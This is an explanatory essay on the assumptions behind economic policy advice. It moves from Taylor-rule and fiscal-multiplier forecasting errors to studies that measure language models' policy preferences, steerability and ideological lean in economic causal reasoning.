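Central banks try to judge how far an economy's output is from its potential, the level it can sustain without pushing up inflation. This difference is called the output gap. Nobody can observe potential output directly, so every figure for the gap depends on an estimate of it.

Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, asked what a simple rule would have recommended in the 1970s, when US inflation was high. The economist John Taylor had proposed the rule in 1993 as a description of good policy. Orphanides (2002), in *Monetary Policy Rules and the Great Inflation*, used a version with unemployment in place of the output gap. With Taylor's weights, it is:

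interest rate = r* + π* + 1.5(π − π*) + 1.5(u* − u)

Here π is expected inflation and π* the target, u is expected unemployment and u* its normal rate, and r* is the neutral interest rate after inflation. Suppose r* and π* are both 2%, and inflation and unemployment are both 6%. Two economists with the same goals will get different interest rates from this rule if they disagree about normal unemployment. An estimate of 4% implies that the economy has slack, and the rule gives a rate of 7%, while an estimate of 6% implies no slack and gives 10%.

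Something similar happened in the 1970s, on Orphanides's account. Official estimates showed a great deal of slack because economists were slow to recognise that growth in potential output had fallen. Orphanides (2000), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, applied the Taylor rule to the data the US Commerce Department had published at the time, and the resulting rates were close to those the Federal Reserve set. Later revisions lowered the estimates of potential output. With less slack, the same rule produces higher rates, so the policy looks too loose in hindsight, though it seemed sound at the time.

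Economists dispute how much of the inflation this explains. Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell (2012), in *Taylor rules and the Great Inflation*, estimated slack from research on normal unemployment published between 1970 and 1977. Using those estimates, they found that the Federal Reserve did not follow a Taylor rule, and they found no evidence that its policy stabilised inflation. If they are right, better estimates were already in print, and the bad baseline is at most part of the explanation. Policymakers may also have responded too weakly to inflation, whatever they believed about slack.

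### Why the errors lasted

The people who used these numbers had reasonable grounds for them. A multiplier of 0.5 matched the IMF's published research and had worked in earlier years. When Blanchard and Leigh ran their regression on forecasts from 1997 to 2008, β was −0.077, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A test on those years would therefore have revealed no problem with the assumption, even though it was about to fail.

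Agreement between institutions offered little protection against wrong assumptions. Blanchard and Leigh found the same pattern in forecasts by the European Commission, the OECD and the Economist Intelligence Unit, with coefficients between −1.1 and −0.4. To a finance minister checking the IMF's forecast, those three would have seemed to confirm it. But all four institutions could draw on the same pre-crisis evidence, so their agreement meant much less than agreement between four independent forecasters would have.

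Only the debt error was uncovered by outsiders. Blanchard was the IMF's chief economist, and Orphanides worked for the central bank whose history he was re-examining. Each of these researchers needed a record of what people had believed at the time, in the form of dated forecasts, a working spreadsheet or data as first published. Blanchard and Leigh then posted their own data and code so that others could check their work.

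Governments do not always publish such tools. Finland's new "debt brake" requires the debt ratio, now about 90%, to fall by at least 0.75 percentage points a year until it reaches 40%. The finance ministry calculates the necessary cuts with an economic model that it has not published. Kyyrönen (2026) had to reconstruct a similar model from the European Commission's framework to test how the results depend on fiscal multipliers and on the lasting damage a downturn can do.

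### From equations to language models

An LLM could make the same mistake as the forecasters of 2010. It learns from past text, and if most of that text describes ordinary times, it may apply a multiplier suited to those times in a crisis. Ministries that consult the same model would also be even less independent of one another than the four forecasters were.

Assumptions are harder to find in an LLM than in an economic model. In an economic model, an economist can look up a coefficient, change it and run the calculation again, as Federal Reserve staff did when they raised the weight on unemployment tenfold. An LLM has no entry for the fiscal multiplier, so even someone with access to all its internal numbers would have to ask it many policy questions and infer the multiplier from the answers. The difference is smaller for official forecasts, which mix equations with judgement. Blanchard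 and Leigh also had to infer what the forecasters assumed, and they described their figure as a guess.

An LLM may not have a single multiplier. An equation gives the same result whenever someone enters the same figures, but an LLM's answer can change with the wording of the question, as Ludwig and colleagues found in their tests on finance and politics. If a model's advice implies a multiplier of 0.5 when a minister mentions debt and 1.5 when a minister mentions jobs, the average of 1 describes neither answer. Testers therefore have to report how much the answers vary and which details of the question change them. The assumption is also harder to correct than one in an equation, because a new instruction may fix the answer to one question and leave others unchanged.

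An LLM is in one respect easier to examine than a human forecaster. Blanchard and Leigh needed two years of growth data to detect the error, and nobody can go back and ask the forecasters of April 2010 what they would have predicted for a smaller cut. A ministry can put thousands of such questions to a model before relying on it, changing one detail at a time. The answers would show what the model assumes, but judging whether those assumptions are right requires a benchmark, which can also be wrong. In early 2010, a ministry that used the IMF's published averages as its benchmark would have approved an adviser who assumed a multiplier of 0.5 and questioned one who assumed 1.6.

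## Choice experiments on what models value

A choice experiment separates how much a model values each goal from what it believes policies cause. A researcher tells the model how a policy will affect outcomes such as unemployment and inflation, asks whether it would adopt the policy, then changes the outcomes and asks again. In a conjoint experiment, a design that political scientists use on voters and officials, the researcher varies several outcomes at once and uses a regression to estimate how much each one affects the answer.

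### Seven outcomes and 64,000 answers

Chupilkin, who works in the chief economist's office of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, ran the most direct test of this kind on economic policy. The model plays an official deciding whether to adopt one of five policies: a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, a trade liberalisation, a tax reform or a package of new regulation. The prompt gives staff projections for the next two years and asks for a whole number from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt), with no explanation.

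The projections cover growth, unemployment, inflation, inequality, public debt, environmental harm and the risk of bank stress. Each takes either a high or a low value, which makes 128 combinations for each policy and 640 scenarios in all. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, answered every scenario 100 times, giving 64,000 answers. The repetition averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but the answers still come from one model, so the paper's margins of error treat the 100 answers to each scenario as a single cluster.

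The regression behind the results is simple:

score = constant + b₁(growth high) + b₂(inequality high) + … + b₇(financial risk high) + error

Each bracket equals 1 if the outcome is at its high value and 0 if it is at its low value. Because every combination appears equally often, each b is the average score when the outcome is high minus the average score when it is low. The average score was 53 with high unemployment and 69 with low unemployment, so b for unemployment is about −16.

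| Outcome at its high value | All five policies | Fiscal stimulus | Interest-rate decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −15.9 | −17.5 | −17.5 |
| Environmental harm | −14.5 | −11.5 | −15.9 |
| Inequality | −14.3 | −12.5 | −14.0 |
| Financial risk | −12.7 | −12.9 | −18.1 |
| Public debt | −9.0 | −9.0 | −9.6 |
| Inflation | −7.1 | −5.9 | −12.9 |
| Growth | +2.9 | +2.2 | −0.5 (statistically zero) |

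High inflation and high debt together lower a policy's score by 16.1 points, about as much as high unemployment alone. The seven effects are nearly additive. They sum to 76 points, close to the actual gap of 73 between the best possible policy (99.3) and the worst (25.9).

In the role of central bank governor, the model gives inflation more than twice the weight it does in the stimulus scenario, but inflation still ranks fifth, behind environmental harm. An adviser with that ranking looks like a poor match for the Bank of England's mandate, which puts inflation first, though confirming this requires checking how large a change in each outcome the model was reacting to.

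### Effects per point

The gaps between high and low values were very different in size. Inflation moved by three percentage points and the debt ratio by thirty. Dividing each effect by its gap gives a figure per point:

| Outcome | Low value | High value | Gap in points | Effect on score | Effect per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | falls by 2 | rises by 2 | 4 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
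| Inflation | near 2% | 5% | 3 | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Growth | 0.5 above forecast | 2 above forecast | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Debt ratio | below 60% | 90% | 30 | 9.0 | 0.3 |

Debt drops from second place among these four to last, and growth, which had looked almost irrelevant, comes close to inflation. The order changes again in the interest-rate scenario, where a point of inflation moves the score by 4.3 and a point on the Gini coefficient moves it by 3.5. The governor therefore gives more weight to inflation than the raw ranking suggests.

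Environmental harm and financial risk were not expressed as numbers, so their effects can't be calculated per point. Unemployment's low value was about 5%. A point of unemployment outweighs a point on the Gini coefficient if unemployment's high value was below roughly 9.5%, and outweighs a point of inflation if it was below roughly 11.7%.

These figures are useful as exchange rates, but they don't rank the outcomes by importance, because a point means something different on each scale. A debt ratio can rise by ten points in one recession, while a four-point change in the Gini coefficient within two years would be extraordinary. On these numbers, the model would accept about 12 extra points on the debt ratio, or about one and a half extra points of inflation, to bring the Gini coefficient down by one point. A finance minister can judge whether a trade like that is acceptable much more easily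 than they could judge a regression coefficient.

The division assumes that every point counts the same. That is doubtful for debt, because 60% is the European Union's treaty limit and 90% is the threshold that Reinhart and Rogoff made famous. A model trained on many discussions of both numbers may be reacting to those two thresholds, in which case a rise from 70% to 80% might hardly affect its choices.

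### Whether the weights are left-leaning

Chupilkin titled the paper *Left Leaning Models* and describes the pattern as what some may call left of centre. The heavy weights on unemployment, inequality and the environment fit that description. But bank stress isn't obviously a concern of the left or the right, and public debt, a traditional worry of the right, has a larger raw effect than inflation.

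The low weight on growth is the weakest part of the case. Growth always beat the forecast, by either half a point or two points, whereas most of the other outcomes switched between reassuring and alarming. The scenarios also separately state much of what makes growth desirable, such as more jobs and lower debt, so someone who values growth mainly for those reasons would also give it little extra weight.

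Because nobody put the 640 scenarios to finance ministers, economists or voters, the results also cannot show that the model is to the left of any of them. A conservative minister, too, might dislike a policy more for raising unemployment than for raising inflation to 5%. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* did include a human benchmark. It compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a broadly representative sample of Americans by asking both which life they would prefer in the same pairs of life stories, which differed in things like income and longevity. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Without such a comparison, the conjoint result supports only the narrower claim that the model penalised the stated rise in unemployment more than the stated rise in inflation.

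### Five models compared

Chupilkin repeated the fiscal stimulus scenario on four more models and found the results remarkably consistent. The order of the effects is indeed similar, but their sizes are not:

| Outcome at its high value | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −17.5 | −36.1 | −12.1 | −41.7 | −22.6 |
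| Environmental harm | −11.5 | −22.6 | −6.8 | −10.4 | −15.4 |
| Inequality | −12.5 | −16.3 | −9.2 | −9.9 | −17.4 |
| Financial risk | −12.9 | −15.0 | −8.5 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Public debt | −9.0 | −17.7 | −6.8 | −5.8 | −12.4 |
| Inflation | −5.9 | −6.9 | −1.7 | −2.4 | −11.9 |
| Growth | +2.2 | +6.3 | +0.3 | +2.6 | −0.9 |

Every model reacts most to unemployment. But the step in unemployment counts about twice as much as the step in inflation for Google's Gemini, and about 17 times as much for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second ratio is imprecise because Sonnet's reaction to inflation is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even so, a treasury that swapped one of these models for the other would get advice that weighs unemployment against inflation differently, and a table of rankings would not show the change.

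Sonnet's scores also have a mean of 48.6 but a median of only 25, so many scenarios must have scored very low while others scored high. Together with the 42-point effect, this suggests that high unemployment worked almost like a veto. That matters because officials ultimately adopt or reject a policy. A fall from 90 to 75 probably wouldn't change the advice, but a fall of 42 points usually would.

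### The revised version and newer models

The results above come from the July 2025 version of the paper, which Chupilkin revised in December 2025. In the new summary, most models strongly prefer high growth, low unemployment and low inequality, ahead of low inflation and low debt. Growth was the least important outcome in the earlier version. The new summary doesn't mention environmental harm or financial stability, and it describes added experiments tailored to particular policies and tests that vary the size of the numbers.

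The summary gives no reason for the change. One likely explanation is the choice of values for growth. If the revised scenarios included weak or falling growth, the effect would have been larger. The new tests also found loss aversion, meaning that a change for the worse moves the score more than an equal change for the better. If so, growth would have seemed unimportant in July partly because no scenario included a loss of growth. Either way, the finding on growth depended on the design, while the weights on unemployment and inequality held up in both versions, including in the monetary policy scenarios.

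The five models in the July version are now several generations old, and there is no known repeat of its full design on the leading models of late 2026. Tests of newer models mostly measure other things. *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, in The Decoder, reports a Washington Post count of how often chatbots gave only a left-leaning answer. The share was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always gave both sides. These percentages are a poor guide to how much weight a chatbot gives each policy goal, because one that presents both sides of a political argument must still rank two budgets when a minister asks it to.

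### Dividing a pot of money

Researchers at the Federal Reserve and Stanford University used an older method from experimental economics, which infers what people want from how they divide money. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and inspect. The main test was a version of the dictator game in which Player A chooses what share of a pot to offer Player B. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so a purely selfish A has no reason to offer anything.

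Most models offered close to half of the pot. Google's Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little. The size of the pot made almost no difference.

To turn these offers into a measure of preferences, the researchers used a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For two players it is:

satisfaction = own money − α × (amount by which one is behind) − β × (amount by which one is ahead)

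α measures how much a player dislikes having less than the other, and β how much the player dislikes having more. Suppose the pot is $100 and β is 0.33. Keeping everything gives the player a utility of 100 − 0.33 × 100 = 67, while an equal split gives 50, so the player keeps everything. If β is 0.6, keeping everything gives only 40, so the player splits the pot. The player switches at β = 0.5, because each dollar given away costs the player one dollar and narrows the gap by two.

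*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles, nearly all of them on human subjects. It found an average β of 0.33 and an average α of 0.47, with wide variation between people and between types of experiment. Cook and colleagues give their estimates for models as logarithms and use α and β the other way round. Converted to the same terms, their estimates correspond to a β of between about 1.5 and 3.7 for all the models except Gemma 3 and Maverick.

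The swapped letters seem to have caused a small mistake. The paper compares the models' dislike of being ahead with a human figure of about 0.42, which is almost exactly the average for being *behind* (0.426) in Nunnari's earlier version of the meta-analysis. The correct figure is lower, so the gap between models and people is wider than the paper reports.

The exact size of the models' β is unreliable, however. A player with a β above 1 would give up money just to reduce its own lead, and Fehr and Schmidt ruled out such values as implausible. Any β above 0.5 also predicts the same equal split, so whether the estimate is 0.8 or 3 depends on how the researchers model random variation in the answers. We can safely conclude only that most of these models split the pot more evenly than the average human β would predict. The study's own summaries differ on how closely this resembles human behavior.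 In the November 2025 version, Cook (2025) concludes that the models' preferences may not perfectly match people's, while the 2026 version concludes that they often align with human norms.

It is also unclear how far the offers reflect a preference. The models had no use for the money, and many recognised the game. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by citing research in which people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%. That research concerns the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in the game Phi 4 was playing, it would have kept the whole pot if its offer had been refused.

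### Changing the answers

Cook and colleagues then tried to change the models' choices, which researchers call steering. Changes in wording had the largest effect. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% of the pot when asked to advise Player A, but offered about 44% when asked to take Player A's place. Llama 4 Scout's offers shifted by a similar amount, while OLMo 2's stayed near half in both roles.

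This difference matters for the conjoint results because Chupilkin cast the models as ministers and governors, whereas a finance ministry would use the model as an adviser. Nobody has checked whether the weight on unemployment persists when the models are advisers, and in the dictator game some models' generosity did not persist after that change of role.

The researchers also disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader with a position worth $100,000 can offer it to a buyer at a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader still gets the full $100,000. The payoffs are the same as before, but the story no longer mentions sharing. Both Llama 4 models now offered no discount, and the other models generally moved towards the selfish answer as the story became more anonymous and abstract. The study did not test policy questions, but a government might similarly get different advice on a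 benefit cut depending on whether its prompt described the cut as "fiscal consolidation" or as taking money from poor households.

Assigned personalities had much less effect. The researchers drew 60 fictional Americans from a published collection, with details such as age, job and home town, and told the models to think like them. The persona explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for every other model. When told to think like an accountant, Mistral Small 3.1 justified a 45% offer by citing professional values. Its explanation changed but its offer stayed generous, which suggests that the reasons an AI adviser gives may not reveal its priorities.

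Control vectors act on the model's internal activity instead of on the prompt. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent". They ran both through the model and recorded the internal numbers at each stage of processing. Subtracting one set from the other leaves a direction, Δ, that roughly represents the difference between self-interest and fairness. When the model later works on a new question, they add a multiple of this direction at each stage:

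next stage = f(current activity + s × Δ)

Here f is the model's normal processing, and s sets the strength of the vector. A positive s pushes the model towards self-interest, and a negative s pushes it towards fairness. The researchers built the vector from the currency story alone, yet it shifted offers considerably in the ordinary dictator game. When s was extreme enough, even Gemma 3 began to share.

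A control vector can be adjusted by degrees, an advantage over an instruction such as "care more about inflation". But using one requires access to the model's internals, which a ministry renting a commercial model normally does not have. Its strength, s, also isn't calibrated in any economic unit. Setting s to 2 does not double the weight on anything in particular, so someone would have to rerun the choice experiment after every adjustment to measure its effect.

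### Looking for a job

The same study tested patience with a harder problem, a standard economic model of job search. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and one job offer at a stated wage. The worker can accept the offer and earn that wage for life, or refuse it and wait for a better one. The worker also has a small chance of dying each day. The lowest wage a worker will accept reveals the worker's discount factor, which is how much a dollar tomorrow is worth compared with a dollar today.

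The average discount factors ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8. Even 0.8 implies extreme impatience when each period is a day, because a dollar next week is then worth 21 cents now. A fiscal adviser that discounted the future at anything like that rate would never recommend an investment that takes years to pay off, such as a railway.

There is little reason to think these numbers describe a settled preference. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted wages below the benefit they would have given up, which no degree of impatience can justify. The smallest, Mistral v0.3, took almost any offer. Larger models usually had a clear minimum wage they would accept, but the discount factors it implied changed when the researchers changed the benefit and the range of wages. Rewording the problem as a job search instead of the sale of an asset raised Mistral Small 3.1's discount factor by about 0.46 but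 lowered Phi 4's by about 0.38.

Steering was less reliable too. Personas had almost no effect, even on Gemma 3. Control vectors could shift Phi 4's patience across a wide range but did not change Gemma 3's. Cook and colleagues conclude that preferences become less coherent and harder to change as a task becomes more complex, and economic policy is far more complex than either of their tasks.

### Social budgets for Spain and Germany

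Dividing a budget is closer to a finance ministry's work. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget for Spain ($390 billion) and one for Germany ($1.2 trillion) among 12 areas and 72 sub-categories. The prompt gave the model the role of a public policy expert and described each country's main problems, such as youth unemployment in Spain and the integration of refugees in Germany. Each model produced six budgets per country, 48 in total.

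All four models gave pensions far less than European governments do. They averaged 15.3% for Spain and 14.1% for Germany, while the reference share, which the researchers built from OECD and European statistics, was 40 to 45%. For Spain, the average amounts to about $60 billion for pensions and other support for older people, compared with at least $156 billion under the reference share. Claude came closest, with 25.6% for Spain, and GPT-4o was furthest away, with 7.9%. Housing received more than four times its reference share, and employment about twice.

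Part of this gap comes from the design. The models had to fund education, the environment, justice and several other areas that take up little or none of the reference budget, so every traditional area was bound to look short of money. A fairer comparison looks only at the five areas that appear on both sides and rescales them to add up to 100%:

| Area | Models' average (%) | Reference (%) | Models, rescaled (%) | Reference, rescaled (%) |
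|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3 | 42.5 | 26 | 49 |
| Health | 18.6 | 27.5 | 31 | 32 |
| Family | 5.9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Employment | 11.2 | 5.5 | 19 | 6 |
| Housing | 8.7 | 2 | 15 | 2 |

The shortfalls in health and family disappear. Pensions still get only about half their normal share, and the tilt towards jobs and housing grows stronger.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán argue that the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment are prominent, more than they reflect government accounts. That is plausible, but the prompts mentioned housing shortages in both countries and unemployment in Spain, so a model that only responded to the listed problems would have produced much the same tilt. Separating the two explanations would require rerunning the test without the list of problems.

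An unusual budget can also reflect a wrong baseline. Governments have already promised most pension spending to people who have retired. A model may give pensions 15% because it values housing more or because it overlooked those promises, and the allocation looks the same either way. Chupilkin's scenarios avoid this problem by stating the outcomes, so they are better evidence about goal weights, even though the task is less realistic.

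The researchers also claim that the bias can't be reduced to left versus right, because a left-leaning model should favour redistribution, including pensions, and these models did the opposite. Pensions are a weak test of this, because in both countries they depend heavily on past contributions and right-wing parties defend them too. The differences between the models support the claim better. Claude gave Spanish pensions more than three times the share that GPT-4o did, which no position on a left–right scale would have predicted. The developers' home countries didn't predict much either. For Spain, the allocations by Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.99, though correlation ignores differences in scale, and Claude gave pensions more than 1.5 times the share that DeepSeek did.

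The paper's significance tests appear to overstate the evidence. With 24 budgets per country, the statistic used to compare the four models cannot exceed 23, yet the reported values reach 49.5. The researchers apparently counted each sub-category as a separate observation, although the entries in one budget depend on one another. The gap on Spanish pensions is clear without any test, since all six of Claude's budgets gave them 24–26%.

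Other allocations varied widely from run to run. Given the same prompt, DeepSeek allocated anywhere from 7% to 24% of the budget to Spanish health care. An official who asked once would have seen only one of those figures, probably with a confident justification. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each produced almost the same budget for Spain and Germany. Only Claude adapted noticeably, putting pensions ahead of health in Spain and health ahead of pensions in Germany.

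### From a forced choice to a memo

The best evidence that models make stable trade-offs comes from finance. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models a choice between investments with different average returns and different levels of risk. For open-weight models, they could measure how strong a preference was as well as its direction. Before a model answers "A" or "B", it computes a score for each, and the gap between the scores sets the odds:

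probability of A ÷ probability of B = exp[(score of A − score of B) ÷ temperature]

Temperature is a setting that controls randomness. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses A 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and 52.5% of the time when the gap is 0.1.

The models were consistent in important ways. They almost never preferred an investment that was worse on both counts, and if they ranked A above B and B above C, they ranked A above C. All twelve were risk-averse, some much more than others. But moving an option to a different place in the list changed its score, and so did adding a third option that nobody should want. These changes in score matter mainly when two options are close. If A scores 1 point higher than B, taking 0.5 off A's score still leaves the model choosing A 62% of the time. If A scores only 0.1 higher, the same reduction lowers that to 40%, so the model usually chooses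 B instead.

Officials often want advice on close decisions. In the worked example of a central bank that weights inflation and unemployment equally, raising rates and holding them had the same loss. A model with those weights could recommend either option depending on which one the memo listed first. Conjoint scenarios can have the same problem if they always list the outcomes in one order, so a careful tester would shuffle them.

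Buchanan and Foster also retrained an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices then matched the target closely. A central bank could in principle retrain a model to apply the weight in its own mandate. It would first have to state that weight as a number, which the Federal Reserve has so far declined to do.

All of these preferences come from short, artificial questions. The investment test allowed only a single letter as an answer, and the conjoint test a single number, with no room for reasoning. A ministry's AI assistant reads long documents, works through an argument and drafts several pages. None of these experiments measures what such a draft would leave out, and the job-search results give reason to doubt that weights from a simple task carry over to a complicated one.

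In a real memo, the model also has to estimate many of the figures that a choice experiment gives it, such as how high unemployment will be if the minister adopts the tax reform.

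## Tests of what models believe policies do

When an adviser writes that a higher minimum wage will reduce employment, most readers take the claim as a report of the evidence, though they may be wary of an adviser who cares more about jobs than prices. This makes a slanted causal belief harder for a minister to discount than priorities the minister doesn't share.

Expectations about the minimum wage also divide along political lines. People with pro-market views expect employers to hire fewer people when labour costs more, while those who favour intervention expect higher pay to support spending and help employers fill vacancies. To test a model's causal beliefs, evaluators ask it which way the effect went in a particular place and time, then compare its answer with what researchers found there.

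### A benchmark of published findings

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, collected 10,490 findings from 2,595 empirical studies published in five leading economics journals and three leading finance journals. Each finding pairs a treatment, such as a minimum-wage increase, with an outcome, such as employment. It also includes a short description of the setting and the result, which is an increase, a decrease, no significant effect, or mixed effects.

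GPT-5 mini read each paper three times, and the researchers kept the pairs it extracted at least twice. Three critic models then graded the entries, and the researchers dropped 27.3% based on the grades. Economics professors checked a sample and approved 86.6% of the entries that had passed, so perhaps one in seven has some flaw.

The test gives a model a study's setting, treatment and outcome, and the model chooses one of the four results. The best of the 19 models chose correctly about 84% of the time. Averaged over all the models and tasks, accuracy was 78% when the study had found an increase and 64% when it had found a decrease, but only 19% when it had found no significant effect. A model that makes this kind of error will tend to tell a minister that a programme does something when the evidence shows no clear effect. Some of these errors are understandable, because a study with a small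 sample can miss a real effect, and the description of the setting may not reveal the sample size.

### Questions on which ideologies disagree

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, used the same collection to test whether models' mistakes lean in a political direction. Four LLMs, from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families, labelled each of the 10,490 pairs with the signs that a pro-intervention view and a pro-market view would predict, without seeing the result. The researchers took a majority vote on the sign for each view, and the two votes differed for 1,056 pairs.

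In 878 of those pairs, the published result matched one of the two predictions. It matched the pro-intervention prediction 507 times and the pro-market prediction 371 times. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the labels. One accepted 94% of them and the other accepted 98%.

The researchers then put the questions to 20 models and calculated two measures:

accuracy gap = accuracy when the evidence favours intervention − accuracy when it favours the market

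error direction = 100 × (errors towards intervention − errors towards the market) ÷ all errors

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and the evidence favours intervention on 50 of them and the market on the other 50. The model gets 40 of the first group right (80%) and 35 of the second (70%), so the accuracy gap is 10 percentage points. Of its 25 errors, 11 are pro-intervention answers where the evidence favours the market, 6 are the reverse, and 8 are answers of "no effect" or "mixed". The error direction is 100 × (11 − 6) ÷ 25 = 20, so the model's mistakes lean towards intervention.

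Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention:

| Model | Accuracy, evidence favours intervention (%) | Accuracy, evidence favours market (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Error direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B | 75.5 | 55.3 | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 75.5 | 58.2 | +17.3 | +12.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.5 | 48.2 | +17.2 | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4 | 64.2 | +10.2 | +0.8 |
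| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1 | 75.5 | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6 | 83.0 | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6 | 69.5 | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4 | 71.7 | −3.3 | −10.2 |
| Average of all 20 | 70.3 | 59.8 | +10.5 | about +4 |

GPT-4o mini, which has one of the largest gaps, also gave heavy weight to unemployment and inequality in Chupilkin's experiment. The gap and this weighting could reinforce each other in a memo.

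The measure of error direction is skewed towards the market because the test contains more questions on which the pro-intervention answer is correct than questions on which the pro-market answer is. Each of the pro-intervention questions is a chance to err towards the market, so an even-handed model would score below zero. The slightly negative scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast therefore do not indicate a pro-market lean. When the researchers compared equal numbers of questions from each side, the number of models whose errors leaned towards intervention rose from 15 to 18.

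The gap was widest in health care (20.2 points) and in welfare and redistribution (14.7). It was just 1.0 point in trade, though only 38 questions concerned trade. Fiscal stimulus and interest rates had no category of their own, so the average gap is a poor guide to how a model would advise a central bank.

Some of the lean predates post-training. The base version of Qwen 3-8B had a gap of 9.9 points, and the gap roughly doubled in the version trained to follow instructions. But newer models tended to have smaller gaps, and developers have since replaced all the models in the table.

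### Adding an example to the prompt

A ministry might try to correct a model's lean by first showing it a relevant finding. Lee and colleagues tried this with a single example from the same area of economics. On questions where the market view was right, showing a case in which it had also been right reduced the share of pro-market answers by 4.6 percentage points on average. The equivalent example for intervention reduced the share of pro-intervention answers by 2.8 points. These comparisons use different sets of questions, so small shifts mean little, but neither result suggests that one example corrects the lean.

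Examples have a much stronger effect when they closely resemble the question. The original EconCausal study matched 415 questions with a finding on the same or a comparable relationship in another setting. For instance, it matched a question about subsidies on an American health insurance exchange with a field experiment in China in which larger subsidies raised insurance take-up. The two studies had found the same kind of result in 291 cases and different kinds in the other 124.

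| What the model saw | Accuracy when the two results agree (%) | Accuracy when they differ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 83.3 | 55.8 |
| The question and an unrelated finding | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| The question and the related finding | 87.7 | 44.3 |

The related finding left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at about 75%, because the gains and losses cancelled out. Models copied the example's answer too readily. A treasury that gives its assistant one foreign study of a wage subsidy may therefore get that study's conclusion back as a prediction for its own country. Correct citations would not prevent this, because a study that is right about the place it examined may not apply elsewhere.

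### Other explanations for the accuracy gap

The published result favoured intervention in 57.7% of the 878 usable questions. A model that had learned this pattern from the literature and relied on it when uncertain would show an accuracy gap without any further slant. As a rough calculation, suppose a model can reliably answer 30% of the questions and guesses the rest, choosing the pro-intervention answer 57.7% of the time. It would score 70.4% when intervention is right and 59.6% when the market is right, almost exactly the average in the table.

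Lee and colleagues point out that the models' answers track this base rate. Among answers that matched one side or the other, 59.5% were pro-intervention, barely more than the evidence warranted. On average, then, the models may be summarising the literature's tendencies without adding a bias.

However, a shared base rate cannot explain the differences between models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both answered about 70% of the 878 questions correctly, yet GPT-5.2's gap was +10.2 points and Opus's was −3.3. Even a reasonable guess can mislead a minister who does not know it is a guess. If a model predicts that health programmes will succeed because most published ones did, it will be least reliable on the programmes that fail.

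The gap might exist because questions on which the market view is right are harder. To check, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate every question's difficulty from 1 to 5, then matched questions from the two sides by difficulty and topic. The gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, and the same 17 models still showed a gap. The check is imperfect because GPT-5 mini was one of the models under test and saw the correct answers while rating. It may have rated a question as hard because the correct answer differed from the one it would have given.

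A more basic weakness is that LLMs assigned the ideological labels. The professors who checked the labels only had to accept or reject them, which is easier than producing them. The labelling models also saw each paper's title, which can reveal the finding. Gemini and Llama models, which took no part in the labelling, mostly show the gap too. This is somewhat reassuring, though all these models learned from similar text.

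Journals may publish a skewed selection of results. If studies of successful programmes are more likely to reach a top journal, both the models and the answer key will be biased towards finding that programmes work. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this but can only partly test for it. When they controlled for the sign of the correct answer, along with topic, difficulty and model, the odds of a right answer were still about 50% higher when the evidence favoured intervention. A simple habit of answering "increase" therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the test doesn't account for studies the journals didn't publish.

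### How large models think the effects are

Policy decisions often depend on the size of an effect as well as its direction. A model that predicts that public spending raises output gets full marks on EconCausal whether it assumes a multiplier of 0.5 or 1.5, and European forecasters misjudged multipliers within roughly that range after 2010. No known test has current models estimate fiscal multipliers across a range of countries and conditions, but researchers have measured some related quantities.

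The elasticity of taxable income is the percentage change in taxable income divided by the percentage change in the share of each extra dollar that taxpayers keep. In *What can LLMs tell us about the ETI?*, DeBacker and Ghenis (2026) told models to imagine being a particular taxpayer whose tax rate was about to change by five percentage points. The models chose from five answers, ranging from a fall in income of 10% or more to a rise of 10% or more. GPT-4o's answers implied an average elasticity of 0.364, within the researchers' benchmark, a published range of 0.25 to 0.40, while GPT-4o mini's implied 1.280.

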